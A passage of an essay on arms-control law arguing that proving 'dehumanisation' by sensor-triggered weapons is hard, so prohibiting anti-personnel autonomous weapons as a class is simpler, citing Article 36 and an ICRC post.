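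Lawyers have experience with similar words. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", and the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted people of them, so a moral term can become workable law. But those cases mostly concerned prisoners, and the judges could hear what guards had done to them. Someone killed by a sensor-triggered gun may never have known that a machine selected them. To prove dehumanisation, a prosecutor would have to produce the target profile and show that no person had considered the victim, so it would be simpler to prohibit the profile itself.

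Some of the movement's own legal work follows this division. In its 2025 briefing, Article 36 asked states to address anti-personnel systems, a class of weapon rather than a wrong, because of bias, specific legal problems and wider ethical considerations. The ICRC published the blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) twelve days after the review conference ended. The first half of its title gives the moral reason, and the second half calls for a prohibition on "anti-personnel autonomous weapons systems".
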